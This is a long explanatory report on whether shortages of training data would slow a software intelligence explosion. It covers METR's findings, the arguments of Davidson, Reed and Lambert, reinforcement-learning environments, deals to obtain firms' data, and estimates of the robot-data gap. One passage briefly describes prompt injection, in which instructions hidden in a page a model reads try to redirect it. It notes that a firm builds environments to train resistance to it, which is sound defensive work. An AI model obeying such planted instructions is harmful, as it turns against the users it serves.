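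METR's findings led Tom Davidson to expect full automation of AI research much sooner, but made him only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Progress doubled although the growth of computing power didn't accelerate, so he now rejects the view that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. A shortage of chips could still become severe a little later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the loop "could go either way", and expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even if the loop is too weak to keep accelerating.

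### How companies make data about AI research

A model can learn to program from the enormous amount of code on the internet, but it can't learn there how a good researcher decides to abandon an experiment after two days, because researchers seldom write that down. AI companies have to produce data on such decisions themselves or pay someone to do it.

In an expert demonstration, a skilled person carries out a task and the model is trained to imitate each step. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models this way. A demonstration for AI research might show an engineer designing an experiment and explaining each choice. Companies can also record researchers' screens during normal work. This takes little of the researchers' time, but a recording of somebody stopping a training run doesn't show why they stopped it. Transformer reports that such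 recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use as they are.

A model can learn in a reinforcement learning environment without a record of how an expert works, but somebody has to define the task, supply the tools and write a score that rewards real success. The start-up Mechanize builds environments out of existing software, which the model must reproduce. This works well for programming because the copy can be checked against the original. Choosing experiments is much harder to score, because the environment would have to either run the experiments, which uses scarce computing power, or predict their results, which is the skill the model is supposed to learn.

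Companies need less of this data the more a skill learned in one environment carries over to other tasks. Forethought considers the carry-over from reinforcement learning fairly limited so far. If that continues, a company may have to build environments for most parts of its research. Anthropic's 378 categories give an idea of the number of parts, and each part might need many environments.

### What the data costs, and why experts limit it

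Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for computing. The real gap between data and computing spending is smaller, because companies also use their own staff and chips to make data. Some people guess that generating data takes around 20% of all computing, which would add billions of dollars to each company's spending on data.

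Even with enough money, companies may not be able to hire enough people with the skills to build good environments. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. One of its projects trains models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. To write realistic attacks, the company needs people who are very good at breaking into AI systems, and McIntyre says there are "only so many" of them to hire. He also says that building environments too quickly produces "slop". Because he sells environments, he has an interest in describing good ones as scarce, but he would also profit from making more if he could.

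Transformer gives no price or building time for a single environment, and the building time matters more here than the price. If an environment takes one expert a month and a company wants 600, fifty experts would need a year. Higher pay would shorten this only if it attracted experts who weren't already building environments for somebody else. If AI did half of each expert's work, the same fifty people would finish in six months, but the company would also have to check that the environments AI helped to build reward the right behaviour.

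Davidson thinks a shortage of data will slow AI research less than other fields. When a model fails at a research task, its developers can watch it fail on their own machines and have other models spend a long time writing demonstrations, tests and new environments for that weakness. Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher who expects a delay of several years, doubts that this covers enough of AI research, which includes coordinating dozens of projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of the knowledge is in individual people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed also expects companies to fail the first time they try to use a new kind of recording, and to lose further months learning how to train on it.

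His argument is most convincing for decisions with slow results. A company can collect thousands of examples of repaired code in a day, but it takes months to find out whether a new research programme was a good idea, and even a large laboratory starts only a limited number of programmes a year.

### How much past progress was really better data

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate from the past rate of algorithmic progress. Davidson thinks it quite plausible that much of this progress came from better data. The study that Dwarkesh Patel commissioned supports him, at least for pretraining, where better datasets explained more of the gains than better network designs did. If data becomes harder to improve, forecasts that ignore this will overestimate the speed of progress.

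The size of the overestimate depends on how much of the progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year. If data accounted for half of this on a logarithmic scale, then data and designs each multiplied efficiency by about 1.73 a year. If data then improved only half as fast on that scale, its factor would fall to about 1.32, and the total yearly gain would fall from 3 to about 2.3. If all of the progress had come from data, the same slowdown would reduce the yearly gain to about 1.73.

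A new way of producing training data has also contributed a lot to recent progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Davidson believes that a shortage of good internet text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that gains from reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. In that case, a graph of capability over time would show no slowdown even though the shortage was holding progress back.

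### Techniques that nobody has written about

Davidson describes a problem that would begin once AI makes major discoveries of its own. Today's models can work with the transformer because they were trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. No such material would exist for a technique that an AI had just invented. AI might therefore match human researchers on methods it learned from them but fall behind them on its own new methods.

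Davidson argues that adding one AI-written paper about a discovery, or a handful, to the next model's training data is not enough, because current training methods require an idea to appear in many different contexts. AI could generate that variety by writing thousands of programs and explanations that use the new technique. This takes computing power, and models often learn less from purely synthetic data than from a mixture that includes some human writing. A company could instead avoid unfamiliar techniques, but it would miss some of the best ones.

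Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". It depends on AI still learning much less efficiently than people when it first matches them at research overall. He expects this because current models make up for inefficient learning with speed, wide knowledge and large numbers of copies. The tax would disappear once a model could master a new idea from a few pages, as a good researcher can. In one part of the article, Davidson says the tax recurs with each new paradigm, but in another he treats it as a one-time effort to develop better learning methods, which would be a much smaller obstacle.

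### Data better than the best human work

So far, companies have improved their data mostly by bringing it closer to the best human work. They filter out bad text and hire experts instead of casual workers. Once the data is as good as the best experts can make it, there is no better human work to copy. Davidson calls this level the "human-quality ceiling" and expects progress to slow when AI has to go beyond it.

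AI can still produce better data than any person. One method, iterated distillation and amplification, gives a model a long time to work on a problem and then trains the next model to reach an equally good answer quickly. When that next model is also given a long time, it can produce an even better answer for its successor to learn from. Reinforcement learning can also exceed human performance, as AlphaZero did in chess, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. But these methods take more computing power than training a model to copy an expert, so they partly replace a shortage of data with a shortage of chips.

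Davidson points out that data in many fields is already close to this level. If AI progress hasn't slowed in those fields, the effect is probably small. METR's results fit that interpretation, but they come mainly from well-specified tasks, where a computer can often check the answer and human examples matter least. They provide little evidence about judging whether a research plan is better than any a human would have proposed.

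### Does the delay stay the same from one step to the next?

Davidson claims that data shortages would slow the acceleration without stopping it. This depends on the shortages delaying each improvement by about the same proportion. He expects them to, because going beyond human data makes the next improvement and the one after it harder by about the same proportion. The table compares different kinds of delay, in months, for a loop in which each step would take two thirds as long as the one before if there were no delays.

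| Effect of the data shortage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 12 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Every step takes six months longer | 18 | 14 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| The handicap starts at 1 and grows 1.5-fold per step | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If the handicap grows 1.5-fold per step, the acceleration disappears, and if it grows faster, each step takes longer than the last. With a fixed delay of six months instead, the steps get shorter for a while, but none can take less than six months.

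A loop that is only just accelerating is much easier to stop. If each step would take 90% as long as the one before, instead of two thirds, the handicap has to grow by only about 11% per step to cancel the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the present loop is near the point where it would sustain itself, so even a slowly worsening shortage could matter.

The handicap is most likely to stay constant if AI makes its own data, because faster AI then also makes data faster. A fixed delay is more likely while human experts have to do part of the work, since they don't speed up when the models do. Davidson expects people to become unnecessary only fairly deep into the explosion, so the delay could affect its early steps. The handicap could grow if each generation's ideas took larger experiments to check. Davidson's argument doesn't rule this out, since he gives reasons to expect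 new data to be harder to produce at every stage but no measurements of how much harder it gets from one stage to the next.

### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models already help build their successors, but thinks friction in the process will use up much of the gain.

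Lambert argues that AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. An agent can run experiments all night to lower a model's average prediction error, but a model with a lower error isn't necessarily more useful, and a company has to improve many abilities at once without damaging others. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from the last 1–3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about AutoML, a set of methods for automatically choosing network designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

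More agents may not help much either. Copies of one model tend to suggest similar ideas, and somebody has to give them work. A researcher can direct three or four agents, perhaps thirty, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem. People will also still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

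METR's estimate of a doubling is evidence against a straight line, at least for Anthropic over the past year. It is weaker evidence against Lambert's main argument, because he expects AI to do well at the well-specified tasks that METR's figures cover. His argument also suggests that more environments might not be enough, because each environment needs a score, and nobody knows how to write one for the judgement he thinks top researchers contribute.

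### What AI researchers named as limits

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. One scientist at a leading AI company saw no limit except "maybe data", and thought it would determine how far self-improvement could go.

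These numbers are weak evidence of which limit matters more. The sample wasn't random, only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and a participant who mentioned computing power didn't necessarily rank it above data. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

The participants agreed more about which skill would be hard to automate. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. A doctoral student explained this partly in terms of data, saying that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but a model tends to learn what is typical in its training data. Two participants thought AI could easily produce ideas but would have difficulty telling which were good.

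Another scientist at a leading company expected human time to stop being a major limit once models could reliably judge their own answers. Anthropic's test of research decisions suggests that models had not reached that point by spring 2026, since they seldom improved on a good human choice.

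## Can an AI improved inside a data centre master work it has never practised?

An AI that emerged from a software intelligence explosion would start with little experience of most jobs outside AI research. Tom Reed thinks it could gain that experience only by working in the economy, which would take years. Tom Davidson thinks it would learn so efficiently that a few months of recordings would be enough.

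### Reed's case that skill needs practice

The argument that Reed (2026) makes in *The Goodhart Singularity* has four premises:

1. An AI becomes good at a task by practising it.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have descriptions of the work but no record of anyone doing it.
3. Better sample efficiency gets more out of each example, but it gets nothing where no examples exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't supply the missing examples.

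Reed concludes that the examples have to come from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive. If so, automating AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is superhuman at everything, though he expects one eventually.

His evidence for the first premise is that AI abilities are uneven. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lost at tic-tac-toe. The start-up Mechanize says that for each of its environments, one engineer spends a week working on one observed failure. Reed argues that companies wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time if skills carried over well between tasks. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, drew a similar conclusion from the training that companies pay for. An automated AI researcher doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides, so a company that trains its models to make them probably doesn't expect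 an automated researcher to solve the problem soon. But slides also bring in revenue now, so a company might pay for this training whatever it expects.

Fixing failures one at a time isn't necessarily slow. If each failure takes one engineer a week, a thousand engineers could fix about 50,000 in a year. The method is too slow only if the economy contains many more separate skills than that, or if engineers can't build good training environments for trades they don't know.

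The second premise explains why AI has advanced faster at programming than at other work. Public code is a record of the work itself, while most writing about other jobs is advice or commentary. Reed compares training on such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. In his experience, Claude writes persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position now.

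This is convincing for surgery and diplomacy but less so for office work. Reed makes an exception for some legal, marketing and communications work, and a finished contract is a large part of what a lawyer produces. There may also be more to learn from existing text than people have learned so far. When the LessWrong writer bturtel argued, much like Reed, that superintelligence requires exploration and feedback from the real world, a commenter replied that nobody has ever combined all the available data, so a better mind could probably go somewhat beyond human conclusions in every field before it needed new data.

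The third premise is true when there is no relevant data, but this is rare. A trainee surgeon who has read the textbooks still can't operate, but needs less practice than somebody who hasn't read them. A more efficient learner would presumably get more out of the same textbooks. How much practice it would still need after reading everything is an empirical question that Reed's argument leaves open.

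### Why simulation might fail

Reed gives two reasons to doubt that AI could make its own practice material. One is that an AI in a data centre can't tell whether it is getting better at a job without seeing the results of real work. This happens even in programming. SWE-bench is a test in which models repair real software, and Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs the automatic grader accepts. He names his essay after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. An AI that improves itself against its own tests may get better only at those tests.

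The other reason, which Reed considers more speculative, comes from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so some of this information does not exist until somebody offers them a product. A simulated customer has only the preferences that the simulator's designer gave it, however intelligent the designer is.

This applies to launching a product or running for office, but much less to wiring a house, where the quality of the job depends on physics and the building code. It also applies to people. An experienced manager who moves to a new market has to learn from its customers, and usually learns faster than a beginner. So a superintelligence would also have to run experiments in such markets, but it might need only a few.

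Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic than Reed. In *From AGI to ASI*, they think AI companies may overcome a shortage of good data relatively smoothly by training on data that AI agents generate as they act in simulations and in the real world. Reed would agree that real-world data can help, so they disagree mainly about how much simulations can contribute.

### Patel and Bradley on learning from deployment

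Patel doubts that companies can train a model in advance for everything a job involves. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and her job involves many such small judgements. A human assistant learns to make them from a few corrections, while building a separate training process for each would cost more than it saved.

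Patel therefore expects most progress beyond human-level AI to come from continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from the work it does. Copies of the model would do different jobs and pool what they learned. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", which could happen even if a software-only one did not. He expects diminishing returns, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work and the millionth very little.

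Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher whom Reed cites, objects to the idea that intelligence can grow inside an AI company without outside help. He also suggests that deploying AI changes the work itself. For example, if AI takes over the routine half of an accountant's job, accountants will spend their time on other problems, and recordings from the year before will include too few examples of those problems.

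Predictions of when AI will achieve continual learning differ. In December 2025, Patel thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the problem easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel still wrote about it as a future development. He compares current models to a line of saxophone students who each get one lesson and leave notes for the next, but no notes would let the last student play well at the first attempt.

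Patel no longer fully agrees with Reed. In 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could invent a human-like learning algorithm. In 2026 he forecast that AI specialised in AI research would quickly lead to more general systems, which is closer to Davidson's view.

### Davidson's case that learning algorithms transfer

Davidson's reply to the sceptics, in the Forethought article on data bottlenecks, distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the algorithm that produced it can also produce a Go player. His argument has three premises:

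1. A software intelligence explosion would produce a learning algorithm about as sample-efficient as a person, or more so.
2. That algorithm would also work well on jobs outside the data centre.
3. AI companies could collect enough data for most jobs within months.

If all three are true, the AI's initial lack of practice doesn't matter much, because it would learn as a new employee does. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

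The first premise requires an enormous improvement in data efficiency. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. That is roughly 100,000 to a million times as much, and Davidson gives a similar figure.

Bigger models alone won't close the gap. Standard scaling formulas add one error for a model's limited size to another for its limited data. In an efficiently trained model, the two are about equal. An infinitely large model would have no size error, so its data error could nearly double without raising the total. Since the data error grows slowly as data shrinks, Patel calculates that such a model would need about a tenth of the data. The gap would still be at least 10,000-fold.

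Davidson lists four other ways to close the gap: better training algorithms, models that learn more from what they read during a task, synthetic data built from a few real examples, and an entirely new approach to AI. He admits it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far. He relies mainly on the human brain as evidence that such efficient learning is possible.

One objection is that evolution trained the brain for hundreds of millions of years, so a child doesn't start from nothing. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. Evolution can't have stored that much knowledge in the genome, so it probably found a good way of learning. Patel makes this point to show how inefficient AI is, but it also supports Davidson's argument, because it suggests that a very efficient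 learning algorithm exists and has a short description. It doesn't show that anyone can find that algorithm quickly. The blogger dynomight doubts that AI can simply copy whatever trick humans use.

### What the transfer examples show

Davidson's evidence for the second premise consists of three cases in which a way of learning worked far from where it started.

| Example | What carried over | What each new field still required | How the learner could tell it had succeeded |
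|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, from one board game to another | The training procedure | Millions of new games, played against itself | The rules decide who wins |
| The transformer, from text to images, audio and robot control | The network design | A large new dataset | Comparison with recorded examples |
| Human learning, from hunting to physics and medicine | The brain's way of learning | Hours to years of study and practice | Teachers, patients and experiments |

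All three examples support the claim that learning algorithms transfer, but the two machine examples do not show transfer without large amounts of new data. AlphaZero needed no human games, but only because the rules of a board game are a perfect simulator that a computer can run millions of times, and a hospital has no such rules. The transformer could learn to recognise images only after people had collected a great many of them. Both examples are consistent with Reed's conclusion.

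The human example is much better evidence for Davidson, because people do learn new fields from little data. But human brains suit modern work partly because people shaped the work to suit them. People invented writing, mathematics and accounting, and kept the versions that other people could learn. An AI that learns differently wouldn't have this advantage in jobs designed for humans, except where its designers copied human learning closely.

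The examples are also well-known successes. Many methods have worked in one field and disappointed in others, and a fair estimate of how often learning algorithms transfer would have to include those.

Davidson also argues that human learning did not evolve to handle algebra, whereas AI companies would deliberately look for algorithms that transfer. They could develop algorithms on mathematics and programming, then test them on World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. They could discard those that failed and check that the rest work on a few real-world jobs.

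This would work well for finding algorithms that transfer between digital tasks. The last step may be harder, because digital tasks share features that other work may lack. A computer can usually restart them at once and repeat them cheaply, and the result is often clear within minutes. On a building site, a mistake may be permanent and come to light years later. An algorithm could pass every digital test by relying on fast, cheap repetition, and then fail where that isn't available. On continual learning, Reed similarly doubts that automated researchers could tell a good learning algorithm from a better one without a varied set of real problems to try them on.

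### What a fair test would look like

Ho and Whitfill say in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the wider debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. An experiment could test the transfer claim well before an intelligence explosion.

The developers would first finish a learning method using only digital tasks. An independent group would then choose the jobs, so that nobody could adapt the method to them. Some of these jobs would be ones that leave few written records. The AI could read anything published, as a human trainee can, and would get 10, 100 or 1,000 hours of recordings or supervised practice in each job. Experienced workers or customers would judge the results, since an automatic score would bring back the problem Reed describes.

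The experiment should also test an older learning method on the same data. Suppose the older method needs 100,000 hours of practice to reach competence in either a programming job or a warehouse job, and the new method needs only 1,000 for the programming job. If the new method also needs about 1,000 hours for the warehouse job, the improvement has transferred. If it still needs 50,000, most of the improvement hasn't transferred.

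A good result would show that AI needs weeks of real practice instead of years. That would be enough for Davidson's argument, and it would not refute Reed's claim that AI needs such practice.

### A thousand people, four months

Davidson argues that collecting the data could be quick. He imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head-mounted video cameras, and says that AI would have 300 years' worth of experience within four months. The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people working for four months gives 4,000 months, or 333 years. At 160 working hours a month, that is 640,000 hours per job.

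Recording 1,000 people in each of 1,000 different jobs would take a million people. If each recorded 640 hours of work for an extra $10 an hour, the total would be $6.4 billion, which AI companies could afford. That would produce about 333 working years of recordings per job. Whether that is enough for an AI to learn the job depends almost entirely on the learning algorithm.

| How much more data the AI needs than a person | What 333 years of recordings would be worth to it |
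|---|---|
| The same amount | 333 years of human experience |
| 100 times as much | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 4 months |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 40 minutes |

The plan would provide far more data than an AI needs to learn a job if its algorithm learned as efficiently as a person, but with an algorithm like today's, it might not provide enough for even the first day of work. The gap between AI and people in the data needed for a single new job is probably smaller than the million-fold gap in total training data, because a model has already learned a lot before it starts. But Patel points out that each additional skill still takes hundreds of experts, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language.

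Even a very efficient learner can't learn from events that the recordings miss. If a dangerous fault occurs once in every 1,000 years of work, there is only about a 28% chance that it appears in 333 years of recordings. In a workforce of 100,000 people, it would happen about 100 times a year. Accident reports and simulators can fill some of this gap, as they do for pilots, but only for faults that somebody has already described.

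Slow outcomes are harder to capture because recording more people doesn't make the outcomes come sooner. Recording a thousand loan officers for four months would show how they decide but almost none of the defaults, which may come two years later. A bank's old files would show both, so existing records are more useful than new recordings for this kind of work.

Like the screen recordings of AI researchers, camera footage doesn't show people's reasons. Reed discusses a more ambitious version with Transformer, in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera, narrates the job and answers the AI's questions. He thinks even this would take months before training could begin. Narration helps, but skilled workers often can't explain how they noticed something was wrong. They also avoid most beginners' mistakes, so their recordings seldom show how to recover from one. An AI would have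 to learn to recover by making mistakes itself, which is closer to Reed's practice than to Davidson's recordings.

Davidson accepts that highly specialised roles would take longer, because the AI would have to follow the one person who does the job. If most jobs are like that of Patel's biologist, this exception covers a lot of the economy. Four-month recordings from a thousand laboratories would show what the laboratories have in common, but would include only four months of data on what is peculiar to each one.

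The four months also don't include the time to set up the recording. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens to train AI. Its technology chief told an employee there was no way to opt out on a work laptop, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) reports that by early June the company let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Later that month it paused the programme because a lapse had exposed sensitive data, according to Stan's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026)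 reported its suspension in September. Accounts conflict on whether Meta ever trained a model on the data.

Meta owned the computers and employed the people, so most companies would find such a programme at least as hard. But its staff had little reason to agree, especially as Meta announced large job cuts in the same month. Paying volunteers seems to work better. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach AI their jobs. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a start-up that pays gig workers to film physical work and whose customers include three frontier AI laboratories. However, volunteers usually can't give permission to film inside their employer's factory or copy the employer's files.

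### Will firms share what they know?

Many firms have a commercial reason to refuse to share their data. If a manufacturer's methods become part of a general AI model, its competitors can use them too. Davidson thinks AI companies could persuade firms by paying them, perhaps in AI company shares, more than they would earn from keeping the data to themselves. The data could be worth more to an AI company because AI trained on it could be useful across the whole economy, while the firm can use the data only in its own business.

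A footnote in the Forethought article explains how such a deal could fail even if everyone stands to gain. Three firms that supply the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, but the third firm now controls the one scarce input and takes $4. The two sellers share the remaining $1, which is less than the $2 they made before. An equal split of the $9 would give each firm $3, so each would rather be the only one to hold out. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is. It depends on each firm having something that the others can't replace, which is more plausible for the makers of chip machinery than for restaurants.

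His preferred solution is an exclusive deal, in which the AI company trains a model on one firm's data for that firm's use only. This protects the firm's advantage but loses much of the benefit of pooling data from many people. If the 1,000 workers are spread evenly across 50 firms with exclusive deals, each model learns from 20 people and gets less than seven years of experience instead of 333. That would be enough for a model that learns about as efficiently as a human, but not for a much less efficient one.

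A market for such data already exists. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) summarises an investigation of brokers who offer companies $350,000 to $1.8 million for their internal documents, emails and messages. In their pitches, the brokers cite more than $45 billion of spending on private data by AI companies, but they have a reason to make the market look large. Defunct companies are especially willing sellers. Futurism reports that SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, handled nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered just over $1 million for the founders, or about $10,000 per deal. This fits the idea that firms guard data for competitive reasons, since a closed firm has no advantage left to protect. However, records from closed firms may be poor examples of how to run a business.

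Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. Davidson also relies on competition, arguing that once one firm in an industry has automated its work, the others can't hold out for long. Competitive pressure is much weaker in public hospitals, courts and schools. Reed, by contrast, thinks that because data is scarce, the firms and governments that hold it have far more bargaining power than they realise, and should use that power as Ukraine does.

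Employees may resist even if their employer agrees, because the recordings could help replace them. They may also object to the loss of privacy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has filed a court brief supporting flight attendants whose union has raised objections, according to its *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. EPIC's general counsel doubts that removing names fully solves the problem.

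Davidson doesn't expect the law to be a strong barrier, because companies already send sensitive data to cloud providers under standard contracts, training can take place on the firm's own computers, and AI will get better at removing protected details. He expects real delays in heavily regulated industries. The comparison with cloud providers fits exclusive deals best. When a hospital lets a provider store patient records, neither the hospital nor its patients have agreed to let the provider use them to train a product for other hospitals.

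### Where the predictions differ

The current boom in data sales doesn't help decide between Reed and Davidson, because both expect companies with today's algorithms to need a lot of data. Both also expect AI to remain uneven for some time after it automates AI research.

Reed predicts that once AI does most AI research, its test scores will improve much faster than its results with real customers. Progress in each trade would depend on when AI started working in it. He thinks AI companies may therefore take over whole lines of business, or even build factories and have the workers wear cameras. If he is right, a company that keeps its best model to itself will fall behind one that releases a slightly worse model early. Patel expects this pressure to release early once models learn on the job, and notes that Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before releasing it.

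Davidson predicts that an AI could spend the whole intelligence explosion inside a data centre and still learn an unfamiliar job about as quickly as a new employee. If Davidson is right, a developer could withhold its model and lose little capability. The amount of data needed to learn each new job should also fall steeply, and by similar factors across very different jobs. Reed's argument implies that it will fall mainly in fields where AI companies already have plenty of practice material.

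## How large is the shortage of robot data, and how fast is it closing?

AI companies started with less training data for manual work than for any other kind of work. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that people had already put on the internet. Brian Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that there is no similar public stock of data for robots.

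Text is convenient training data because it already contains the next word that a language model has to predict. To train a robot the same way, developers need a record of what the robot sensed at each moment, such as camera images and joint positions, and how its motors moved next. A cooking video contains only part of this record. It shows a hand cracking an egg, but not the angles of the finger joints or how hard the fingers pressed.

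### Where the 100,000 years come from

*Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known estimate of the shortage. By its count, a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. By August 2025, the largest reported dataset of remotely steered robots held about one year of recordings, which many robots working in parallel had taken almost a year to produce. At that rate, producing a robot dataset as large as a vision-language model's would take about 100,000 years.

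The gap is about 876 million hours. In that time, a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would read 13 trillion words, which is near the low end of Patel's estimate for frontier models.

The estimate assumes that a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a frontier language model, and that an hour of robot movement is as useful for training as an hour of reading. Nobody has good evidence for either assumption. GPT-3, which was already useful for some commercial writing, was trained on text that would take only about 1,700 years, or 15 million hours, to read. If robots need only that much data, the gap is about 60 times smaller.

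The estimate also assumes that only recordings from robots count, and that companies keep collecting them at the 2025 rate. Goldberg doesn't expect that rate to last. He uses the estimate to argue that companies should put simpler robots to work now, and he accepts that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots.

### From one year of recordings to more than a hundred

Collection has grown a lot since then. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist announced a robot model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings from devices that people wore while handling objects. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the dataset was growing by over 10,000 hours a week. Five months later, the company's next model, GEN-1, had more than 500,000 hours of training data. A steady 10,000 hours a week would have brought the total to about 490,000,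 so the published figures don't show much acceleration.

Build AI, which films factory workers through camera glasses, released 10,000 hours of footage in November 2025, 100,000 in December and a million in April 2026, according to Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*. A dataset from the company Lightwheel will contain 100,000 hours of first-person activity across more than 15,000 tasks, though the launch included only the first 10,000 hours (Stephens, *EgoSuite-Open100K*). In November 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA published 100,000 hours of its million-hour Human-1M dataset and kept the rest (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*).

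| Dataset | Date | Hours | Who or what moved | Share of 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in Goldberg's estimate | August 2025 | about 9,000 | Robots | 0.001% |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | People with wearable devices | 0.03% |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 | People with wearable devices | 0.06% |
| Build AI's largest release | April 2026 | 1,000,000 | Factory workers | 0.1% |
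| Human-1M, including the unpublished part | November 2026 | 1,000,000 | People with head and hand tracking | 0.1% |

The largest dataset grew more than a hundredfold in eight months, mainly because companies began recording people instead of robots. Only the first row counts as robot data under Goldberg's definition, which requires motor commands.

If we assume for now that all of these hours count and that the industry collects one million in the first year, the time it needs to close the gap depends mostly on how fast collection grows.

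| Hours needed | No growth | Collection doubles each year | Collection grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million (GPT-3's text) | 15 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 88 million (a tenth of Goldberg's gap) | 88 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 876 million (Goldberg's gap) | 876 years | 10 years | 4 years |

If data collection doubles every year, overestimating or underestimating the shortage by a factor of ten shifts the estimated date it closes by only three or four years.

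There are enough people to sustain such growth. In the tenth year of doubling, companies would collect about 512 million hours, which would take 256,000 people working 2,000 hours each. If each person earned an extra $10 an hour for wearing the equipment, the extra pay for all 876 million hours would total $8.8 billion. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Recording robots instead would take just as many people, plus a robot for each.

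### What an hour of recording contains

Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely, produces the data that most closely matches what the robot needs, because the robot can make every recorded movement and its motors' positions are known exactly. But each hour of data requires a robot and an operator, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching, so they handle objects clumsily. Generalist adds that delays and poor views make them slow, and a robot that imitates them will be slow too.

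Generalist mostly avoids this by giving people "data hands", wearable pincers that record small movements and images during manual work (described in the news article *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*). The wearer feels the object and works at a natural speed. The recordings don't show how a particular robot's arm and motors would produce the same movement, so the model has to learn that separately.

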